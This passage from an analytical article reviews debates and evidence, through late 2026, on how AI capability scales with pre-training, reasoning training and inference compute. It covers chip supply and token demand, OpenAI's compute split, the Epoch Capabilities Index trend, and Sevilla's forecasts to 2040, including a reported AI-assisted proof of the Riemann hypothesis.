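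Ord's most striking claim was that a step like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more reasoning compute. He assumed that matching 100× more training takes 1,000× more inference, and that matching 1,000× more inference takes 1,000,000× more reasoning compute. The result is very sensitive to both assumptions. The token counts that Ruiloba Portilla collected imply that each order of magnitude of training is worth about 1.2 of inference, where Ord used 1.5. The o1 charts imply that each order of magnitude of inference is worth 1.8 of reasoning compute, where he used 2. With these lower values, the million becomes about 20,000. Reaching that would still take seven years at 4× growth a year, so Ord's warning about cost holds even with the lower estimate.

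### Replies and later experiments

Jean-Stanislas Denain replied to Ord in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* in February 2026. He agreed that extra inference is often the more efficient choice for tasks a model can already solve that way, and that reasoning training works largely by making longer outputs useful. But he disagreed about how long the cost would last. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million for a similar score. After allowing for GPT-5.2's higher price per token, Denain estimated that the cost had fallen roughly 3× in eight months, or about 5× a year, the bottom of the 5–10× range he gave for the general trend. He warned that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small models trained to imitate larger ones.

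This is a stronger reply to the worry about a permanent cost than to Ord's point about the frontier. Last year's ability will become much cheaper, but users of the best available model will still pay for long answers.

Ryan Greenblatt made a different objection in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. A model will use more tokens on a week-long task than on an hour-long one, just as a person would need more time. Greenblatt counts this increase as inference scaling only when the cost rises relative to what a human would charge. The objection largely doesn't apply to Ord's results for fixed tests, since the questions stay the same size. It matters more for claims that AI labour will become uneconomic as models attempt longer tasks.

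Denain also doubted the 10,000×, because Ord had read it from a few points on unlabelled charts and because better algorithms can change the slope. His evidence was *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, who used more than 400,000 chip-hours to find out how reasoning training scales. They modelled the share of problems solved, R, as a function of reasoning compute C:

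R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. The researchers fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000 chip-hour run on an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the second half. Denain interpreted the results as showing that their best method had more than twice the slope of the kind of algorithm DeepSeek had used for R1, though at much smaller scales than o1 or o3.

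These results support both sides. Many of the choices that Khatri and colleagues tested changed only how fast a model approached its ceiling, but some raised the ceiling. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, for example, raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Ord's slopes are therefore not fixed. But the formula describes one model on one set of problems, and in that case the gains do run out. A larger model had a higher ceiling, which suggests that developers can't scale reasoning training indefinitely without going back to pre-training.

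In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pre-trained small models on human chess games, taught them to write out possible lines of play, and then used reinforcement learning to reward them for solving puzzles. As the compute budget grew, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. Models pre-trained on more games also learned faster during reinforcement learning. A mathematics model with a billion parameters showed the same pattern. Applying these results to frontier models is an enormous extrapolation from chess, but if they hold, more pre-training makes reasoning training more productive, and a developer with a growing budget should increase both pre-training and reasoning training.

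### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, the company's very large model from earlier that year. A forecaster relying on training compute would not have expected this. Sevilla, Denain, Ho and Yafah Edelman offered an explanation in Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

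Until late 2024, most developers had used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, which includes reasoning training and everything else after pre-training. The new methods let developers cut pre-training compute to roughly a tenth without losing performance. In the authors' illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same result with only $20 million of pre-training, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million.

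The tenfold saving matches Ho and Berg's estimate and has the same weakness, since part of it comes from longer answers, which shift some of the cost from training to inference. With Ho and Berg's even split, the saving at equal answer length would be nearer 3×. A smaller model is also cheaper to run per token, which offsets some of the added inference cost.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, but Sevilla and his co-authors thought this would have taken too long. Post-training needs many experiments and specially prepared data, and experiments on a larger model are slower and more expensive. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming, and customers had been waiting for a GPT-5 since 2023. So OpenAI scaled post-training as far as it could on a smaller model. Sevilla and his co-authors counted only the final training run. They thought that with experiments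 included, GPT-5 had probably taken more compute than GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

They expected the dip to be temporary, for the same reason You had given in May. Post-training compute could grow so fast only while it was a small part of the total. In their illustration, it was already a tenth of pre-training compute, and at 10× every four months it would match pre-training four months later. They thought such growth could not last much more than a year. They therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, though they acknowledged that shortages of good data or training tasks might be harder to overcome than they expected.

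They were right. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and said it came from the company's largest training run, on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, these were Nvidia's newer Grace Blackwell chips. Each does about 2.5 times as many operations per second as an H100. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The GPT-6 cluster was therefore about 2.5 to 6 times as powerful, and even at the low end it could have matched GPT-4.5's training compute in 40% of the time.

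Pre-training also returned. Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, told reporters that the company had used the 100,000 chips for pre-training, according to *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, a report by 吕 (2026) for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The earlier pause may have been partly due to the time needed to build data centres. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Rohan Pandey, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued that people were dismissing pre-training before the necessary data centres existed.

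### Has reasoning training caught up?

At xAI, compute for reinforcement learning apparently caught up with compute for pre-training only two months after You's article. The company's launch video for Grok 4, in July 2025, included a chart, which Ord reprints, that showed about as much compute for one as for the other. If xAI measured compute in chip time, reinforcement learning probably used fewer FLOP. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15–35% of their peak speed in pre-training and only 5–20% in reinforcement learning, so equal chip time might mean about half the FLOP. At the growth rate You described, compute for reinforcement learning would double in about five weeks.

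Evidence for other developers is thinner. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, disclosed using more compute for reinforcement learning on its Composer 1.5 model than for pre-training the base, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a company blog and a weak source. The industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) wrote in January that the leading labs were concentrating on scaling reinforcement learning and getting major gains from it. Ord guessed in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not quite at parity but probably close. GPT-6 then raised the level that reasoning training had to reach at OpenAI. The company has described "big bets" on both stages without giving the split.

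You's argument about growth rates has therefore held up well. Growth of 10× every four months is 1,000× a year, while Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put growth in total compute spending in late 2026 at 4× a year for Anthropic and 3× for OpenAI. There is much less evidence of the slowdown in progress that he thought might follow.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of trend by how well each predicted later results. On three of four measures, including Epoch's own capabilities index, separate straight lines for reasoning and other models predicted best, and the line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. The exception was WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. The study is strong evidence that progress sped up when reasoning models arrived, but weaker evidence that it had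 not slowed again by April 2026. This is because most of the eight kinds of trend could only be straight or bend upwards, and none allowed for both a speed-up in 2024 and a later slowdown.

GPT-6's results make a slowdown look unlikely, at least in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, against 83% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model. On a computer-use test, Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes a task, while Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. But on a broad index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Astra scored 61.2 and Sol 60.9.

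OpenAI also reports that Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps. Ord had expected most further gains from reasoning training to require ever longer answers. But Astra also had more pre-training, so its shorter reasoning is mainly evidence against his premise that pre-training had stalled, and only weak evidence against his estimate of the returns to reasoning training.

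## Inference supply and revised forecasts, late 2025 to 2026

Longer reasoning can let a model do more, but each task then uses more chip capacity. In two newsletter articles, Sevilla and his colleagues estimated how much of this reasoning the available chips could support.

### Counting digital workers

In October 2025, Sevilla, Denain and Ho estimated how many human-equivalent workers OpenAI could run on tasks its models could already do. In Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, they divided the tokens GPT-5 could generate in a day by the tokens a human worker would need for a day's work.

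They estimated OpenAI's daily token volume in two ways. The first used computing capacity. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s for running models, which could deliver about 10^25 FLOP a day. They guessed that GPT-5 uses 50 to 300 billion parameters for each token, at 2 FLOP per parameter, which allows roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second used usage figures and gave a similar answer. About 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day at 4,000 tokens each make 16 trillion tokens, and business customers might add a quarter of that, for a total of 20 trillion. The median of the combined estimate was 19 trillion.

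It is much harder to estimate how many tokens equal a day of human work. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would give OpenAI the equivalent of 80 million workers. But this assumes that a token of GPT-5's output is worth as much as a token of human thought. The alternative estimate used software tasks from METR, an organization that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, a working day takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI would have the equivalent of 2.4 to 24 million workers.

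Combining the two approaches gave a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million, but the article's summary line gives "tens of millions". An older method, which divides OpenAI's compute by an estimate of the human brain's compute, yields about 100,000 workers. Sevilla and his co-authors call this 500 times smaller than their own estimate, but 7 million is only 70 times larger. A factor of 500 would fit an estimate of about 50 million, so both it and "tens of millions" may be left over from an earlier draft. The 7 million follows from the published steps and is the better figure to use.

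The estimate measures capacity, since GPT-5 could do only some of a human employee's work and ChatGPT's users were already using those chips. It also depends on how long the model thinks. If each task took ten times as many tokens, OpenAI would have a tenth as many workers. Price was less of a constraint. An hour's debugging cost $1 to $10 in tokens, compared with $50 to $100 for an engineer, so customers could often afford much longer thinking than OpenAI had the chips to provide for everyone.

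### Supply and demand for tokens

Luke Emberson and Sevilla extended the estimate to the whole world in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026). They imagined that all 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, were running Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter Chinese open model.

A model handles a request in two stages. It first reads the whole prompt in parallel, at a speed limited by how fast the chips can do arithmetic. It then writes the answer one token at a time. For each token, the chips have to fetch the model's parameters and stored data about each user's text from memory, so memory speed limits this stage. When the chips serve many users together, they can use each fetch of the parameters for all of them.

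Suppose B users share a rack of 72 GB200 chips, and each sends a prompt of 8,000 tokens and gets an answer of 1,000. In milliseconds, the batch needs approximately:

arithmetic: 1.5 × B

memory: 869 + 0.5 × B

The rack can access memory and do arithmetic at the same time, so a batch takes as long as the slower of the two. With 100 users, memory access takes 0.919 seconds, and the rack generates about 109,000 tokens a second. With 869 users, both take 1.3 seconds, and the rate reaches about 667,000 tokens a second. Adding more users doesn't raise the rate further, because arithmetic is the limit.

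Emberson and Sevilla calibrated their model on 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which has essentially the same design, and found that in practice chips reached about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of peak memory speed. This lowered the estimate to 400,000 tokens a second per rack. The 27,000 racks of GB200s could therefore generate 10.8 billion tokens a second, and the 21,000 racks of GB300s raise the total to about 20 billion. Longer prompts, which are common for coding agents, reduce this sharply.

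For comparison, Emberson and Sevilla cite an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that all providers together process about 5 billion tokens a second. That total includes prompts, so the third column below converts it to output tokens using the supply estimate's ratio of prompt to answer. The last column applies Emberson and Sevilla's growth rates of 10× a year for demand and 3.4× for supply.

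| Prompt / answer (tokens) | Supply (output tokens per second) | Current use at the same ratio | Years until use reaches supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 / 1,000 | 20 billion | 560 million | 3.3 |
| 25,000 / 1,000 | 6 billion | 190 million | 3.2 |
| 128,000 / 1,000 | 500 million | 39 million | 2.4 |

By this count the world was not yet short of chips, even for long prompts. Emberson and Sevilla argue that a shortage could come sooner because of how much programmers might use. Reports suggested that Meta's employees averaged about 1 million output tokens a day and that some Apple engineers had budgets for up to 25 million on a model like Kimi. If the roughly 14 million software engineers who use AI daily used as much, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. Emberson and Sevilla point out that the chips would struggle to meet this demand with the longest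 prompts, for which the supply is 500 million a second. But their figures for Meta and Apple assume 25,000-token prompts, for which the supply is 6 billion. That would narrowly cover even the highest demand, though at those growth rates demand would exceed supply within five months.

The crunch could come sooner because developers need many of the chips for research, users are not spread evenly over the day, and the best models are probably larger than Kimi K2.6. But the calculation also leaves out about 60% of the world's AI computing power, which could delay the crunch. Market prices suggest that chips were scarce. The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* reported that the price of renting an H100, a chip from 2022, had risen by around 30% since November. Anthropic had also cut its customers' quotas at peak hours.

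Emberson and Sevilla expected a crunch to raise the price of the largest models and everyday users to move to smaller ones that would soon match today's best. The supply of inference for agents has since grown faster than they assumed. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, it rose 4.6× in the year to November 2026, because newer chips improved in memory and communication as well as arithmetic. That is still less than half the 10× growth in demand.

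### How OpenAI divides its compute

OpenAI's compute spending appears to have moved in 2025 toward the roughly even split between training and inference that Erdil had argued for and Sevilla had found plausible for the company. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on inference, or 26% of the total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts total spending in 2025 at $16.3 billion. Subtracting the $9 billion that OpenAI had projected for research and development leaves about $7 billion for inference, or 45%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) also describes the 2025 split as roughly even.

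Erdil's prediction therefore looks accurate for 2025 but not for 2024, when research and development took nearly three times as much as inference. Barnett had guessed that reasoning models would leave the balance roughly unchanged, but inference's share rose by almost 20 percentage points in a year. It is still far below the roughly 90% in Ord's scenario. At Anthropic, most of the spending in 2025 still went to research and training.

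The result also depends on what counts as training. Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models. If only those runs count as training, inference made up 78% of combined compute spending on training and inference. Counting all research and development compute suits Erdil's argument better, because experiments also improve the next model.

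But research and development now includes a lot of inference, because reasoning training uses it and researchers increasingly have AI agents write their code. According to Epoch AI, the value of the coding agents' work for OpenAI's researchers was doubling roughly every month in the autumn of 2026. Counting inference for both research and customers, it probably took well over half of the compute. That is closer to the other possibility Ord had described, in which developers use inference compute internally to improve their models.

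### A steeper trend

Epoch AI measures overall progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on it and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI fitted one line to the ten non-reasoning models that set a record between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, and another to the thirteen reasoning models that set one after September 2024. The line for non-reasoning models rises 6 points a year, and the line for reasoning models rises 14.

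When o1-mini appeared in September 2024, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the older line, a jump equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. By June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 set the last record in the data, the reasoning line was about 18 points above an extension of the older line. Roughly three-quarters of that gap therefore came from faster growth, and the rest from the initial jump.

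This analysis follows Epoch AI's April 2026 test of eight kinds of trend curve. The researchers fitted each curve to the early part of the data, measured its error in predicting the next six months, then added one more AI model to the data and repeated the process. They also checked whether leaving out individual models changed the ranking of the curves. They ran both tests on the ECI, a combined mathematics index, WeirdML and METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

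Separate lines for reasoning and other models fit the data best overall, but several upward-bending curves fit individual measures nearly as well, so the exact rate of growth is uncertain. WeirdML, the one measure without a speed-up, is a weak counterexample because it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. A more serious limitation is that the three measures that accelerated mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reasoning training works best. Other abilities may not have sped up as much.

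Ho and Berg's central estimate was that reasoning was worth about 10 times more pre-training compute. At growth of 4× a year, compute takes 1.7 years (log 10 / log 4) to increase tenfold. With better algorithms included, effective compute was growing 12× a year and would increase tenfold in only 11 months, which is close to the nine-month jump on the ECI. But a one-off tenfold gain cannot explain a lasting change in slope, because it would have produced a new line parallel to the old one.

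The steeper slope is a bigger problem than the jump for forecasts based only on pre-training. If each tenfold increase in effective compute still added as many points as it did before 2024, effective compute would have to grow around 300× a year to produce a gain of 14 points a year. The old relationship did not hold for GPT-5, which scored 12 points more than GPT-4.5, about two years' progress at the old rate, with probably less training compute.

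It is harder to say whether the faster trend will last. Ord's and You's arguments imply that progress should slow once reasoning training is no longer a small, cheap part of the total. The ECI shows little sign of a slowdown so far. The record rose at nearly 15 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5, and at the same rate from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. No model beat Fable 5 in the remaining three months of the data, but Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top two places. The forecasting group AI Futures Project also found in 2026 that coding agents had improved faster than it expected and that METR's time horizon was still growing rapidly.

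The supply of chips could still cause a slowdown. At the end of 2025, the five leading developers used about 6 million H100-equivalents. Emberson and Sevilla's figures imply a world total of more than 20 million, so the five had a little under 30%. Spending on compute is growing 3× a year at OpenAI and 4× at Anthropic, while new capacity worldwide has grown only about 2.5× a year since 2024. If all five developers grew at such rates, their share would roughly double in two years, to nearly 60%, and could not keep rising much longer. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)*, You warned that this could slow progress in the models as well as their deployment. The faster trend has lasted longer than a jump that needed little compute should have, but it has not yet been tested by slower growth in compute.

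### Sevilla's forecasts to 2040

In September 2025, Sevilla and Edelman, Epoch's head of data and trends, said on Epoch's podcast what they expected to happen if current trends continued. The published transcript rarely labels its speakers, but the order of the turns makes it fairly clear who gave which forecast.

Sevilla's most likely date for AI that can do every cognitive task as cheaply as a human was 2034. Edelman said 2035, with a 90% interval from 2027 to 2045 or 2050. Sevilla stressed that his median, the date by which he gave such AI even odds of arriving, was later than 2034 because he saw more ways for progress to slow down than to speed up. He said it was "potentially a decade later", which would be around 2044.

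Sevilla reached 2034 mainly by extrapolating training compute. He and Edelman expected a run of 10^29 FLOP by 2030, the same figure Sevilla had given in 2024, even though Edelman thought growth was already slowing from 5× a year towards 2.5× or 3×. Those slower rates are consistent with the forecast if growth starts from Epoch's estimate for Grok-3, 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP in early 2025. At 3× a year, training compute reaches 10^29 FLOP around the start of 2030, and at 2.5× around the end. Sevilla then allowed for perhaps another factor of 100 by 2034, which gives 10^31 FLOP. This happens to be the middle of the range from 10^26 to 10^36 that he had given Filan a year earlier.

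Reasoning training plays almost no part in this forecast. Sevilla mentioned it as the step from Grok 3 to Grok 4 and as one reason developers keep pre-training runs short, but he did not give it its own growth rate. The omission affects the date less than it might seem, because he based the date on total training compute and on past jumps such as GPT-2 to GPT-4. But those jumps happened when more compute mostly meant more pre-training, and the ECI suggests that the gain in ability from a given increase in compute has since changed.

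Inference has a larger role, which is to run AI systems that do research. Edelman thought that inference compute might multiply the labour going into research by 100 or 1,000. Sevilla was more sceptical because he expected better algorithms to depend mostly on large experiments, so extra researchers would soon be waiting for compute. He also argued that even if experiments mattered less, the AI researchers would need compute to run.

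He expected economic growth in the United States to rise from about 2% a year to perhaps 4% by 2030, and to about 10% by the mid-2030s. Much faster growth would require robots, because Americans spend only about 30% of their working time on tasks that can be done remotely. In the scenario he and Edelman considered most likely, AI and robots could replace nearly all human labour by about 2040. They did not trust their models at all beyond that point.

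The compute-crunch article of May 2026 is the latest item on Epoch AI's list of Sevilla's publications as of early December. It adds a limit on how widely people could use such AI but does not revise the forecast dates.

### The forecasts in late 2026

One of Sevilla's predictions has already come true. He expected that by 2030 AI would do most of the work of solving a famous problem in mathematics or physics, with some human mathematicians guiding it. He gave the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as an example, though "maybe not that specific one". Edelman said she would not be that surprised if AI solved it within five years.

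Fourteen months later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The result closely matches what Sevilla described and came about four years before his deadline, the end of the decade.

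The proof makes Barnett's 3-in-5 forecast look more likely than it did, and he has more than a year left. It is not quite what he predicted, because his forecast was about AI working alone on arbitrary statements. Alpöge helped choose the approach, and solving one famous problem does not establish a success rate.

Barnett also expected AI that reliably operates a computer to arrive significantly later than superhuman mathematics, and he seems to have been right about the order. OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra for filling in online forms, updating customer records and testing websites, but the model scored only 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. In November 2026, Epoch tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. This result also fits Erdil's view that models would find it hard to learn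 a job as a new employee does, although a test at one small institute cannot show why they fell short.

Erdil correctly predicted that progress would speed up in 2025 and how large the next models would be. Grok-3's training compute was within a factor of two of the 3 × 10^26 FLOP he forecast. But the larger models contributed less than he might have expected. GPT-4.5 beat the November 2024 version of GPT-4o by about 8 points on the ECI, while o1, which OpenAI probably built on GPT-4o, beat it by 13.

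Their longer-term forecasts are still unresolved. In a 2025 podcast debate, Erdil's median date for economic growth in the United States to exceed 5% a year was about 2055 to 2060, and Barnett's was about 2035 to 2040, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*. Sevilla's most likely path would pass 5% in the early 2030s, before Barnett's median. If Sevilla's median path runs a decade behind his most likely one, it would pass 5% in the early 2040s, much closer to Barnett's date than to Erdil's. Success in mathematics does little to show which of them is right, because Erdil had expected mathematics to be among the easier things for AI to learn.
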